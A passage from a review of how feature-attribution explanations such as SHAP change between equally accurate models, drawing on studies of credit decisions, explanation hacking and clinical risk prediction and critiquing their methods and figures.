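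For rankings, they start from one order and produce two randomly altered copies of it. The probability of a copy is multiplied by a factor *q*, between 0.3 and 0.5, for each pair of features in the wrong order. The threshold is the smallest average distance between copies, which is 0.298 for the top three features in their German credit data.

The study covered four datasets and five kinds of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. The table gives run-to-run results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, which had the highest rates of change in the top three. Each run repeats only the explanation, using the same model.

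| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 6% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 43% |

By Euclidean distance, about 0% of the same pairs were above the threshold. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability, and the changes in the top three are large enough to matter to an applicant. The contrast between 0% and 49% is less informative, because the Euclidean threshold is very lenient and the other is very strict. With ten features, it is about 0.125, but on Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random samples of 100 people were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from an explanation that used all the training data. Only 6.7% of people in that dataset became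 seriously delinquent, so most predicted risks are probably low and a total attribution of 0.4 is far too large for them.

The Jaccard threshold has the opposite problem. Replacing one feature in the top three gives a distance of 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the reported percentage is useful as a measure of how often the set changed, but it does not show that explanations varied more than the randomised rankings. If the set changed in 28% of pairs on German Credit, the average distance there was at most 0.28, below the 0.298 of the randomised rankings.

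### When the model matters more than the noise

On the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, with exceptions for some kinds of model. On the two large datasets, the reverse was true. This fits the earlier finding that fitted models vary less when there is more training data. The reference sample had 100 people whether the dataset had 400 or 45,000, so there was no reason to expect less noise from the explainer on the larger datasets.

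The result for large datasets therefore depends partly on how much computing time is available. When Hwang and colleagues raised the reference sample on Give Me Some Credit from 100 to 1,600 people, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 people in the training data reduced that share to about zero. But larger samples take more computing time, and even with 100 reference people, one round of explanations for the 9,000 test cases in Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

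The German Credit results are harder to interpret because the software used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets of the dataset's 16 features, and the explainer seed did not control which ones. This may have added noise to the comparison between retrained models and made inter-model variation look larger. The other datasets have few enough features for the main method to use every subset.

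One way to make explanations repeatable with little computation is to summarise the reference population with a fixed number of typical profiles, found by a clustering method called k-means. This greatly reduced run-to-run variation, but it also changed the explanations. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations had a different top three from the one based on all the training data, compared with 6% for random samples. The profiles amount to a different reference population, so the software was consistently calculating a slightly different quantity.

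Explanations can vary from run to run even for confident predictions, so a lender could not catch every unstable explanation by sending only borderline cases to a human reviewer. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. The borderline predictions generally had less stable explanations, but for several kinds of model on Give Me Some Credit, feature rankings changed more for the confident predictions. This is likely because somebody with a very low predicted risk may have many small attributions of similar size, which a little noise can reorder.

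The refused applicant from German Credit whose top three reasons were all replaced had a predicted risk of 0.94. Over five runs, the credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and the number of existing credit lines from second to eleventh. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

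### Ten good models on 81 datasets

Hwang and colleagues compared only models of the same kind. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) compared models of different kinds on 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each. The datasets combined three levels of each of four properties: the number of features, the correlation between them, the number of curved effects and the number of interactions. For each dataset, the researchers kept the ten best models, all within three percentage points of each other in test accuracy, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value.

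Across all the datasets, the gap between a feature's best and worst rank averaged only about 10% of the number of features, or two places in a dataset with 20 features. Some features moved much further. In the dataset shown in detail, one feature ranked first under one model and eleventh out of 20 under another.

Three percentage points is a fairly generous tolerance. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a developer could sometimes have good reason to prefer the best of the ten models to the worst. The gap between best and worst rank also tends to grow as more models join the comparison. Rankings over a whole dataset can also hide larger changes for individual people, or changes that cancel out.

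Because the data were simulated, Wang and colleagues could check the rankings against the process that generated the outcomes. The more the ten models agreed on the ranking of features, the closer SHAP rankings tended to be to the true one, with a correlation of 0.79 across datasets. Agreement between the models' predictions was barely related to how accurate the rankings were, with a correlation of 0.09. Researchers can therefore compare explanations across models to help them see when not to draw conclusions about the world from one model. Agreement between explanations is weaker evidence about whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, where the correlation was 0.33.

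### Choosing a model for its explanation

If equally accurate models give different reasons, whoever chooses the model can also choose the reasons. The lender in the earlier example had an income-only model and a history-only model with the same expected error. If it preferred not to tell people they were refused for low income, it could deploy the history-only model. The explanations would be faithful, because that model ignores income. An auditor who checked only whether the explanations matched the model would find nothing wrong.

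*X Hacking* (2024) names this practice by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. The experiments used *AutoML* software, which trains and tunes many models automatically. The software searched for accurate models without regard to SHAP, and the researchers looked at the explanations afterwards. Several of the models reversed the slope between a feature's value and its SHAP value, compared with an ordinary random forest. Someone who wanted to argue that the feature lowers the outcome rather than raising it could have reported one of these models. Such a search won't always produce the desired explanation in a reasonable time, but someone cheating more deliberately could direct the search towards it.

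Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a measure of how exposed a set of models is to this kind of selection. They call it *explanation hackability*, and it depends on the feature that appears most often in the models' top k:

$$\text{XHack}=1-\max_{j}\frac{\text{near-equivalent models with feature } j \text{ in their top } k}{\text{all near-equivalent models}}.$$

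If the most common top-three feature is shared by only four of ten near-equivalent models, the hackability is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A value of 0 means that all the models share at least one top-three feature.

Two models can have a hackability of 0 and still give different reasons, so Woźnica and colleagues' claim that no manipulation is possible at 0 without losing performance is too strong. Models A and B above both have income in their top three, so their hackability for *k* = 3 is 0, but they have different leading reasons and contradict each other on debt ratio. For *k* = 1, their hackability is 0.5. Hackability also cannot reach its nominal maximum of 1, because each model must put *k* features in its top *k*. With 20 features and *k* = 3, at least one feature must appear in 15% or more of the models' top-three lists, so hackability cannot exceed 0.85.

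They used the measure to compare two AutoML packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, several of them about credit. Each package had two hours per training run. With models selected by AUROC, AutoGluon's hackability was close to 0 on most datasets at small tolerances, while H2O's was markedly higher and varied more across datasets. Both rose as the tolerance widened, but the gap remained. The small tolerances are the relevant ones here because the widest, 25% of the best score, would put a model with an AUROC of 0.60 in the same set as one with 0.80.

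The researchers measured feature importance differently for the two packages, which weakens the case for preferring AutoGluon. For every AutoGluon model, they scrambled each feature and recorded how much performance fell. For H2O, they used the package's own version of this method for most models, a separate calculation for combined models, and the size of the internal weights for neural networks. Two H2O models could therefore rank features differently just because the rankings came from different formulas, which would raise H2O's hackability. Woźnica and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap between the packages.

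The number of models differed too. The researchers limited H2O to 20 models because it ran out of memory when it trained more, while AutoGluon had no such limit. One dissenting model can raise hackability to 0.25 in a set of four, but only to 0.02 in a set of 50. Yet somebody who wants a particular explanation needs only one model that gives it, and may be more likely to find one among 50 than among four. AutoGluon's low scores show that its models mostly share a top feature, but its users may still have no trouble finding an exception.

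## Credit decisions: how often the stated reasons change with the model

When a lender swaps one good credit model for another, most people get the same decision, but often for different reasons. The main evidence comes from Brunet and colleagues, who trained more than a thousand models on each of three real datasets. The reasons they list are individual features, such as repayment status in a particular month. Broader reasons, such as missed payments in general, seem to be more stable, though the evidence for that is mostly simulated or indirect.

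### Swapping one good model for another

Two of the three datasets are about credit. In UCI Credit Card the models predict missed payments, and in Give Me Some Credit they predict serious delinquency. In the third, from the insurer Porto Seguro, they predict which drivers will file a claim. Brunet and colleagues set aside 30% of each dataset for testing. On the rest they trained 408 combinations of model and hyperparameters, covering logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 1,224 models per dataset.

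From these they formed two sets of near-equivalent models. The first contains the 36 models with the highest AUROC, which can differ in kind, settings and seed. They made the second by training the best combination of model and settings 100 times, changing only the seed. They then computed SHAP values for 1,000 people from the test data under every model. The reference was either an imaginary person with average values for every feature or a sample of 100 real people.

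The table gives the percentage of comparisons between two models in which a person's top three reasons differed, and the percentage in which at least one of those reasons was a contradiction.

| Dataset | Reference | Different reasons, 36 best models | Different reasons, seed only | Contradiction, 36 best models | Contradiction, seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | Average person | 83.5 | 72.1 | 46.6 | 7.9 |
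| UCI Credit Card | 100 people | 79.4 | 51.1 | 36.5 | 2.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Average person | 66.9 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 100 people | 59.9 | 35.6 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Safe Driver | Average person | 78.4 | 48.1 | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| Safe Driver | 100 people | 76.6 | 43.4 | 13.0 | 0.2 |

Changing only the seed changed the top three reasons in a third to nearly three quarters of comparisons. It rarely reversed the direction of a reason, whereas choosing among the 36 best models did so much more often. That gap partly reflects differences in training data, because each seed in the search also selected a different 70% of the development data for training, while the 100 retrainings all used the full development data.

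These percentages are also not quite the rate at which refusal letters would change, because the 1,000 people include many whom a lender would accept. Brunet and colleagues rank features by the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign, so a top-three list can include features that helped the applicant. A lender would leave those out when explaining a refusal.

For one person in the UCI data, the retrained models gave contradictory reasons. Brunet and colleagues ranked people by how well the 100 models agreed on each person's top five reasons and picked the person at the 10th percentile, so about 90% of people had more consistent explanations. The models predicted similar risks for this person, but pay_2, one of several features that record monthly repayment status, was among the top five reasons under some models and pushed the prediction the opposite way under others. Neighbouring months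 contain much of the same information, so the models may just have divided the weight between them differently, as in the earlier example with income and payment history.

### Decisions and predictions are a poor guide

Decisions changed much less often than reasons. With the cut-off set to accept half of all applicants, two models disagreed about whether to accept someone in 4.35% to 12.7% of cases, depending on the dataset and the set of models. Since the top three reasons differed in at least 35.6% of comparisons, more than a fifth of comparisons in every setting must have changed the reasons without changing the decision. Since comparing decisions misses these cases, a lender could instead look for people whose predicted risk varies from model to model and treat their explanations with more caution. Brunet and colleagues tested this idea with a measure called *epistemic uncertainty*.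 If *n* models give a person default probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, it is

$$H\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\Bigr)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i),\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

*H* is largest when *p* is 0.5 and is zero when the outcome is certain. If two models both give a probability of 0.5, the measure is 0 because their predictions are the same. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, it is 0.37.

On UCI Credit Card and Safe Driver, this measure was almost unrelated to how well the models agreed on a person's top five reasons, with rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit, the correlations were between −0.34 and −0.58, so people with more uncertain predictions tended to have less stable reasons. A lender couldn't know in advance which pattern its data would follow, so it would have to compare the models' explanations directly.

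These results date from 2022 and don't cover boosted trees, which Hwang and colleagues did include in their retraining experiments.

### From single features to broader reasons

Some of the disagreement is between features an applicant would hardly tell apart. For example, two models' lists count as different if one has payments 30 days late and the other has payments 60 days late instead, but a lender might describe both features as missed payments.

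In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo give an example of how much this can matter. They simulated 50,000 credit card customers and explained refusals by a neural network. For one refused applicant, three closely related features about overdue accounts made up 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap between the applicant's score and that of an acceptable reference applicant, and the age of the applicant's credit history made up 26.5%. When the researchers treated the three overdue features as a single group, the group made up 76% of the gap and credit age 30%, with small negative contributions from other groups.

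Another model could split the same 77% total evenly among the three overdue features. Each would then have just under 26%, and credit age would become the leading reason, although the overdue features together would still matter more than twice as much. The order would stay the same in the grouped explanation.

Evidence from real credit records is similar. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) evaluated commercial and open-source explanation tools on US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, collaborated with two Stanford professors on the study, and its funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. Even the better tools sometimes picked different features for the same refusal by a complex model. Most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers accounted for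 correlations and combined related features, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late.

That comparison varied the tools and kept the model fixed, so it is only indirect evidence about how reasons vary between models. The same mechanism should apply, though, because near-duplicate features also let two models divide the same information differently. Grouping produces broader reasons, which give the applicant less information. If the reason is "revolving credit", the applicant can't tell whether the balance is too high or the credit limit too low.

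### Simulated refusals with known risks

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested grouped reasons on artificial data in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They generated five sets of 300,000 credit records, using their own formula for each person's risk of default. They trained boosted trees on 100,000 records from each set and chose a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. Their features fall into six groups: revolving credit, missed payments, age of the credit file, recent applications for credit, instalment loans and public records.

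In each set, the study compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had only just passed. It then calculated a Shapley value for each group of data by replacing the passing person's data with the applicant's, one whole group at a time.

Sudjianto and Burakov explained each refusal twice against the same 50 people, once with the trained model and once with the true formula. The leading group was the same for 93.2% of applicants. The top two groups overlapped by 94.4%, so at most about 11% of applicants got a different pair. They also trained models with two other software packages for boosted trees, and these gave the same leading group as the first model for 94% to 97% of applicants.

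This is far more stable than Brunet and colleagues' results, but much of the design favours agreement:

- The trained models were almost as good as possible. Their AUROC was between 0.863 and 0.869, while the true formula reached 0.865 to 0.870. Two models that both come close to the same true formula can't differ much from each other.
- All three packages build the same kind of model, and the researchers used the same tree depth, learning rate and stopping rule for each.
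- Missed payments led for 57% of applicants and revolving credit for 26%. Even two unrelated explanations with these shares would have the same leading group about 40% of the time.
- The models shared the same comparison people. Only 78% to 82% of those who passed under the first model would also have passed under one of the others, so lenders that chose their own comparison groups might agree less often.

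The simulation therefore shows that reasons can be stable when they are broad and the lender has plenty of informative data, but not how often real lenders' reasons would change. Sudjianto and Burakov also applied their method to real FICO data on home equity loans, but the true risks in that data are unknown, and they compared the software packages only on the simulated data.

### The comparison group can matter more than the model

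Changing the comparison group had a larger effect than changing the model. Sudjianto and Burakov first drew the 50 people at random from those who had just passed, then switched to those whom the model's trees sorted most similarly to the applicant. The switch changed the leading group for 32% of applicants, even though the model stayed the same.

The table shows the most extreme case of a switch from missed payments to revolving credit. Attributions are in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default.

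| | Applicant | Random people who just passed | Most similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revolving credit limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Accounts 90 or more days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Attribution of missed payments | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Attribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Attribution of credit file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap in score | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

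The first group used as much of their available credit as the applicant did but had fewer late payments, so late payments account for the gap. Everyone in the second group had late payments, as the applicant did, but used about half as much of their available credit. As in the LendingClub example, each explanation is correct for its own comparison.

A lender that never changes its model could still change a third of its leading reasons by changing the comparison group. This affects how we should measure variation between models, because if two lenders use different models and different comparison groups, either difference can make their explanations disagree.

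### Models that can only move in one direction

When the comparison people were chosen at random, the applicant in the table also lost points for the age of the credit file, even though the oldest account was more than 24 years old. Most people would call that reason absurd. Some lenders and credit bureaus constrain their models to prevent such reasons. For example, under a *monotonic constraint* on missed payments, an extra missed payment can never lower the predicted risk if everything else stays the same.

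McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax made the case for this in 2021. Their paper, *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, compared NeuroDecision, Equifax's own constrained neural network, with unconstrained models. Equifax has a commercial interest in the result. In one comparison, two neural networks predicted missed payments on subprime car loans from the same 56 features. In the unconstrained network, a larger overdue amount improved the credit score, which the researchers attribute to correlation between features. The model with weights of (1.2, −0.2) in the earlier example has the same fault.

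McBurnett and colleagues also report that 99.79% of the unconstrained network's reasons differed from those of the constrained one. The figure counts any difference in content or order, so it doesn't by itself show that the unconstrained network's reasons were nonsense. With 56 features, many of them presumably correlated, two sensible models could also disagree very often. They didn't report how often two constrained networks would disagree, which is needed to tell whether constraints make reasons more stable.

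A second comparison used data on 45,000 customers of a European lender. NeuroDecision and unconstrained boosted trees were about equally accurate, with AUROCs of about 0.711 and 0.712. For one customer, SHAP showed that the boosted trees counted a high ratio of loan payments to income in the customer's favor. This single example does not show how often that happens.

If a constrained model is as accurate as an unconstrained one, a lender has a good reason to prefer it, because the constraint rules out indefensible reasons. Nair and colleagues also argue for constraints and found no loss of accuracy in their simulated data, where the constrained network had a test AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.787 for the unconstrained one. However, they had designed the data to mimic real credit behaviour, and the test set had only 5,000 customers, so this is weak evidence that constraints don't reduce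 accuracy in practice.

Constraints can also remove a true reason. The odd result about credit file age above was correct for the artificial population, which Sudjianto and Burakov had built so that, among people using much of their credit, those with younger files were less likely to default. Forcing the model to treat an older file as always lowering the risk would have produced more acceptable reasons but a less accurate description of that population. The simulation wasn't designed to show whether real borrowers behave this way.

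### What constraints do to contradictions

Constraints prevent contradictions if we compare the applicant with a single reference person. The Shapley value for missed payments is then a weighted average of changes in the score, each caused by replacing the reference person's number of missed payments with the applicant's. If the applicant has missed more payments, none of these changes can lower the risk in a constrained model. The Shapley values from two constrained models can therefore differ in size, but they can't have opposite signs.

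With a group of reference people, the guarantee fails. Suppose the applicant has missed one payment, while half of the reference group has missed none and the other half has missed two. In model A, the first missed payment adds 0.10 to the predicted risk and the second adds 0.02. In model B, the first adds 0.02 and the second adds 0.10. The applicant's attributions are

$$\text{A: }\tfrac12(0.10)-\tfrac12(0.02)=+0.04,\qquad \text{B: }\tfrac12(0.02)-\tfrac12(0.10)=-0.04.$$

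Both models satisfy the constraint, yet their explanations contradict each other. McBurnett and colleagues avoid this problem by using the best possible value of every feature as the reference, so no feature in a constrained model can appear to have helped the applicant.

Two constrained models can still give entirely different reasons without contradicting each other. In the earlier example, a constraint would exclude only the model with a negative weight, leaving the income-only and history-only models.

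Brunet and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common. In each row of their table, subtracting the contradiction rate from the disagreement rate gives the minimum share of comparisons in which the top three reasons differed without any contradiction. This minimum is at least 33% in every setting, and when the models differed only in their seed, nearly all the disagreement was of this kind. Preventing contradictions alone would therefore leave most of the instability, although these models were unconstrained and constraints might also make the remaining reasons more similar.

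### Faithful explanations of complex models

Advocates of constrained models often claim that nobody can explain unconstrained ones reliably. Companies have interests on both sides of this argument. Zest AI's *Modelexplainability reexplained* (2025) disputes the industry's push for "interpretable" models and defends the company's own method for explaining complex ones. The FinRegLab study, which included Zest AI among its seven companies, provides more independent evidence.

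Blattner and colleagues applied the tools to 3,000 refused credit card applicants to find the four features that drove each refusal. The models ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of features. For each applicant, the researchers looked for the person with the most similar values on those four features. If the four features explain the refusal, the model should refuse this person too.

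For complex models, the best tools passed this test. They all used SHAP and picked the features that most raised the predicted risk. On average, the model would have accepted only 4% of the similar people, compared with 33% when the researchers matched on four random features. Tools based on LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, did much worse, with 28% accepted. SHAP tools that ranked features by absolute size, as Brunet and colleagues did, were also less reliable, with up to 24% accepted. This is another reason not to read Brunet and colleagues' percentages directly as rates for refusal letters.

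A second test changed the four features to see how far the predicted risk fell. With complex models, changing the best tool's four features brought only 15% of refused applicants below the cut-off, compared with 2% for random features. Blattner and colleagues attribute the low share partly to the large number of features, each with a small effect. That probably makes short lists of reasons less stable as well.

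The study shows that some tools can identify relevant features of a complex model, so a lender doesn't have to choose a simple model to get a useful explanation. Two models may still give different reasons, and Blattner and colleagues doubt that they should always agree. They consider agreement desirable for learning what leads people to default, but not necessarily for explaining one model's refusals. US notices have to explain the refusal itself, because the reasons must relate only to factors the lender actually scored, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out.

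## Clinical predictions: how the named risk factors change with the model

Equally accurate clinical models can also give different risk factors, but the evidence is less direct than in credit. Brunet and colleagues counted how often a person's own reasons changed. Most of the clinical studies below instead rank risk factors by average importance across many patients, which can hide changes in individual patients' reasons.

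### Five models of death from covid-19

*Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* (Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho, 2026) compared five models on 4,377 adults with covid-19 from five Brazilian hospitals. The models predicted whether patients would die in hospital, using 22 features including age, vital signs and blood tests from around the time of admission. Four (random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) combine many decision trees. The fifth, TabPFN, is a neural network its developers had already trained to work on small tables of data.

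On the combined data from all the hospitals, every model had an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.86. With about 1,300 test patients, chance could produce a gap of 0.01, so the models performed about equally well overall.

The models' predictions for individual patients were much less alike. The researchers measured similarity with R², the share of the variation in one model's predictions that a straight-line fit to another's explains. It ranged from 0.56 for random forest and LightGBM to 0.80 for XGBoost and CatBoost. The lower figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. LightGBM gave most patients a risk close to 0 or 1, while random forest put more of them in between, so R² would be below 1 even if both models ranked patients in the same order.

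All five models were right about 66.5% of the test patients, and all five were wrong about 11.5%. For the remaining 22%, at least one model predicted death and another predicted survival.

The models also differed more in accuracy within some hospitals than they did overall. When the researchers trained and tested them separately at each hospital, CatBoost had an AUROC of 0.90 at the second hospital and TabPFN had 0.82, although few patients died there. At the largest hospital, no model did better than 0.72. The combined AUROC was higher, probably partly because death rates ranged from 7% to 61% between hospitals, so a model can improve its score by distinguishing which kind of hospital a patient came from.

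The study's evidence on explanations is weaker. It reports that respiratory rate had more influence in CatBoost than in the other models, and that platelet count had less influence in LightGBM, but it bases this on a plot of the average characteristics of the patients each model got wrong. Such a plot can show that CatBoost's errors are concentrated among patients who breathe fast, but not how much the model relies on respiratory rate. The researchers computed SHAP values, but used them to find the most important features across the models, not to compare the models' reasons for each patient. The study therefore shows that near-equivalent models can make different predictions about who will die, but provides little evidence of how often they give different reasons.

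### Opposite reasons for the same patient

In an earlier study, *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) did compare explanations for individual patients. They trained four models on records from US intensive care units, using mostly the features of APACHE IV, an established score for how ill a patient is. They then used SHAP to explain all four models' predictions for two patients.

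The first patient had a temperature of 40.6°C and survived. In random forest and logistic regression, the high temperature was the second most important factor in favour of survival, but its influence differed in the other models. Random forest and naive Bayes (a simple model that treats the features as independent) predicted death, while the other two models predicted survival.

The second patient died, as all four models had predicted. The patient's low white blood cell count pushed the logistic regression prediction towards survival, but it pushed the prediction from AdaBoost, another combination of decision trees, towards death. Brunet and colleagues measured this kind of contradiction in credit, and a clinician who looked only at the predictions would not have noticed it here.

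A fever of 40.6°C is an odd reason to predict survival. A likely cause is that the data records each patient's most abnormal value for each vital sign and blood test in the first 24 hours, so the temperature can be either a fever or dangerously low. Logistic regression has only one coefficient for temperature. If very cold patients often die, the model can predict a better chance of survival with every extra degree, even at 40.6°C. The same limitation could explain why it counted a low white blood cell count in favour of survival, if high counts are dangerous. But random forest can treat high and low values separately, and it also counted the fever in favour of survival, so the single coefficient can't be the whole explanation.

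Random forest, AdaBoost and logistic regression performed similarly, with AUROCs of 0.871, 0.863 and 0.855. Naive Bayes was clearly worse at 0.816, so its explanations matter less here. The two models whose explanations for the second patient contradicted each other were only 0.008 apart, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

The AUROC also doesn't measure whether predicted risks match actual death rates, which would matter to a clinician. Random forest had the best AUROC, but among patients to whom it gave a 60% risk of death, only about 30% died.

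Some of the disagreement may come from the explanation method. Stenwig and colleagues accounted for correlations between features when computing SHAP values for logistic regression, but estimated the values for naive Bayes with a slower, general-purpose method. As the hiring example showed, different versions of the Shapley value can give different attributions even for the same model. Two patients are also too few to show how common contradictions are.

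### Rankings that mostly agree

Pressure injuries are wounds that form when part of the body presses against a surface for too long, usually because the patient can't move. *Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries* (Levy, Lima and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 kinds of model on 57,227 hospital stays, of which only 241 led to a recorded injury. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.91 ± 0.034, while random forest and XGBoost had 0.89. The difference is within that margin, and the test data contained only about 48 injuries, so the three models were about equally accurate as far as the data could show.

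The researchers averaged the size of each feature's SHAP values over the test patients. Nutrition, activity and moisture were highly important in logistic regression but not in the two tree models, which gave more weight to smoking. Friction, mobility and whether the patient was eating by mouth were highly important in all three models. The overall rankings were strongly correlated, and for the two patients whose explanations the paper shows, the models made similar predictions for similar reasons.

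Part of the difference may come from features that carry overlapping information. Nutrition, activity, moisture, mobility and friction are all parts of the Braden scale, which nurses use to score a patient's risk of pressure injuries. A frail patient is likely to score badly on several of them at once, so one model can rely on mobility and friction while another also uses activity and nutrition. Levy and colleagues point to interactions between features as another cause, since the tree models can represent them and their logistic regression did not.

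They recommend that a clinical expert choose, from the best-performing models, the one whose risk factors best match the expert's clinical perspective. They prefer logistic regression here, partly because earlier studies support nutrition and activity as risk factors. This is a reasonable way to avoid a model that would draw nurses' attention away from nutrition. But if the expert chooses a model because its explanation fits existing beliefs, the explanation is not independent evidence for those beliefs.

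Highly correlated rankings can also differ in their top features. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* (Deshmukh, Mahajan and Wani, 2026) uses a survey of 1,600 adults in informal settlements in Pune, India, to predict three mental health outcomes from 18 features. It compares the average SHAP rankings of three kinds of boosted trees. The table lists each model's three most important features in order, with the range of rank correlations between the models' full rankings.

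| Outcome | LightGBM | XGBoost | Gradient boosting | Rank correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor wellbeing | Sleep, occupation, family type | Sleep, family type, chronic illness | Sleep, occupation, working hours | 0.84–0.88 |
| Anxiety | Sleep, working hours, education | Sleep, family history of mental illness, education | Family history of mental illness, sleep, working hours | 0.93–0.95 |
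| Insomnia | Working hours, sleep, social group participation | Social group participation, working hours, sleep | Working hours, sleep, social group participation | 0.86–0.95 |

For poor wellbeing and anxiety, no two models have the same top three features, even though their rankings of all 18 features correlate at 0.84 or more. Much of that correlation comes from features that all the models rank low, such as debt and screen time. For poor wellbeing, XGBoost ranks chronic illness third and LightGBM ranks it ninth. Deshmukh and colleagues write that all three models had the same leading feature for every outcome, but their rankings show this only for poor wellbeing.

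They also describe the three models as near-equivalent, which is only partly true. In their own statistical test, LightGBM was significantly better than the other two models in every comparison except the one with XGBoost for anxiety. For insomnia, the AUROCs were 0.988, 0.984 and 0.984, and few people would choose a model over differences that small, even if they are significant. For poor wellbeing, however, LightGBM had 0.977 and gradient boosting 0.950, so a developer could justify preferring LightGBM. Some of the variation in the first row of the table may therefore come from a difference in model quality.

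The AUROCs are suspiciously high for predicting insomnia or anxiety from a short questionnaire. The researchers found that the 16 areas they sampled fell into a few repeating profiles, with similar outcomes and residents. The models may have partly inferred the profile of a person's area from features such as occupation and family type. If so, the rankings may not hold elsewhere.

### Comparing a SHAP list with a significance test

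New models often replace older statistical ones, so a hospital may want to know whether the risk factors will change. Jensen, Zargari Marandi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19 using machine learning and non-machine learning*, using data on 2,625 patients from an international trial of covid-19 treatments. They compared two machine learning models that predicted death within 90 days with a Cox model that a team including some of them had published earlier for the same trial. A Cox model estimates how much each factor multiplies a patient's risk of dying at any given time.

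Five risk factors appeared in all three models: age, the level of breathing support, the inflammation marker interleukin-6, and two measures of the amount of virus. Three others appeared in both machine learning models but not in the Cox model, and four appeared only in the Cox model.

These counts exaggerate how much the models themselves disagree, because the lists come from different procedures. For the machine learning models, a risk factor is one of the ten features with the largest average SHAP values. For the Cox model, it is any feature with a statistically significant effect. A feature can have a significant effect and still matter little to most predictions, or matter a lot without reaching significance. Several of the differences also have simple explanations:

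- The Cox analysis never included D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, so it couldn't have identified it.
- The final Cox model didn't include the National Early Warning Score, which combines several vital signs and overlaps with the level of breathing support.
- The Cox model divided patients by whether their lymphocyte count (a type of white blood cell) was at most 1.5 billion per litre. An earlier version with a cut-off of 0.9 did find an association with death.
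- One of the four factors found only by the Cox model was an estimate of kidney function. Hospitals calculate it from creatinine, which was in the top ten of one of the machine learning models.

The two machine learning models, CatBoost and a random survival forest, make a fairer comparison because both lists give the top ten features by SHAP value. The lists share eight features. The models had slightly different tasks, though, since CatBoost predicted whether a patient would die within 90 days, while the random survival forest also used the time of death.

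CatBoost's AUROC was 0.91 and the Cox model's was 0.90, but these figures don't establish that the models are nearly equivalent. CatBoost's figure comes from 525 patients held out from training, 52 of whom died. The Cox model was fitted to the whole trial population, which tends to make a model look better than it is. CatBoost also averaged only 0.86 in cross-validation on the training data, so its 0.91 may be partly luck.

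Jensen and colleagues conclude that the factors found by all the models are the most robust. That fits the simulations by Wang and colleagues, in which rankings tended to be more accurate when models agreed on them. Jensen and colleagues also trained four other classifiers whose cross-validated AUROCs were within 0.02 of CatBoost's. Comparing SHAP values across those five classifiers would have been a cleaner test of variation between models, but the researchers computed them only for CatBoost and the survival forest.

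### How a list of settings chooses the genes

In cancer research, the explanation is often the main result, because researchers use lists of important genes to decide what to study next. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* shows that such a list can depend on a routine tuning choice. The study used a public collection of cancer samples to train logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Trying 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 data splits produced 10,000 models.

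The models' average accuracy was 98.4%, and those with strong penalties were on average only 0.21 percentage points more accurate than those with weak ones. But the two groups ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for models with strong penalties in 73 of the 100 splits, and never for models with weak ones. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for models with strong penalties and in 87 for models with weak ones.

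Correlated genes are a plausible cause, since the penalty affects how a model divides weight between features that carry the same information. When the researchers replaced the genes with uncorrelated combinations of them, the explanations no longer separated into groups. The replacement also discarded much of the other information in the data, so this result doesn't prove that correlation was the cause.

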